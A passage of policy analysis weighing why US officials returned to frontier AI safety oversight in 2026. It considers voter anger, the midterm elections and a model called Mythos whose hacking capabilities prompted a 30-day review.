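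Public anger probably mattered as well. By May, voters were rebelling against data centers and graduating students were booing speakers who promoted AI. The midterms were less than six months away, so Trump's advisers may have been acting in anticipation of the election, much as senators are said to have done in 2024. Anger can help explain why officials wanted to do something about AI. But voters angry about electricity bills were not asking for a 30-day review of a model's hacking skills, and Mythos explains that review much better than their anger does.

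The recovery fits the explanation that concern faded because serious harms had not arrived. On that explanation, concern would return with serious harm or new evidence of danger, and it did return soon after such evidence appeared, in the field where the evidence was strongest. The recovery does not fit the simplest version of the election explanation well, because Trump, who had cancelled safety testing, brought back a voluntary form of it after about sixteen months. The election explanation fits the record on binding duties better, since no federal requirement had replaced Biden's reporting rule nearly two years after Trump revoked it.

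The events of 2026, however, are much better evidence about why officials returned to frontier safety than about why they had left it. Nearly all the explanations for the retreat allow for a recovery after a shock as large as Mythos. Lobbyists could have weakened safety policy in 2024, or politicians could have lost interest in it, and a model that alarming might still have brought it back.
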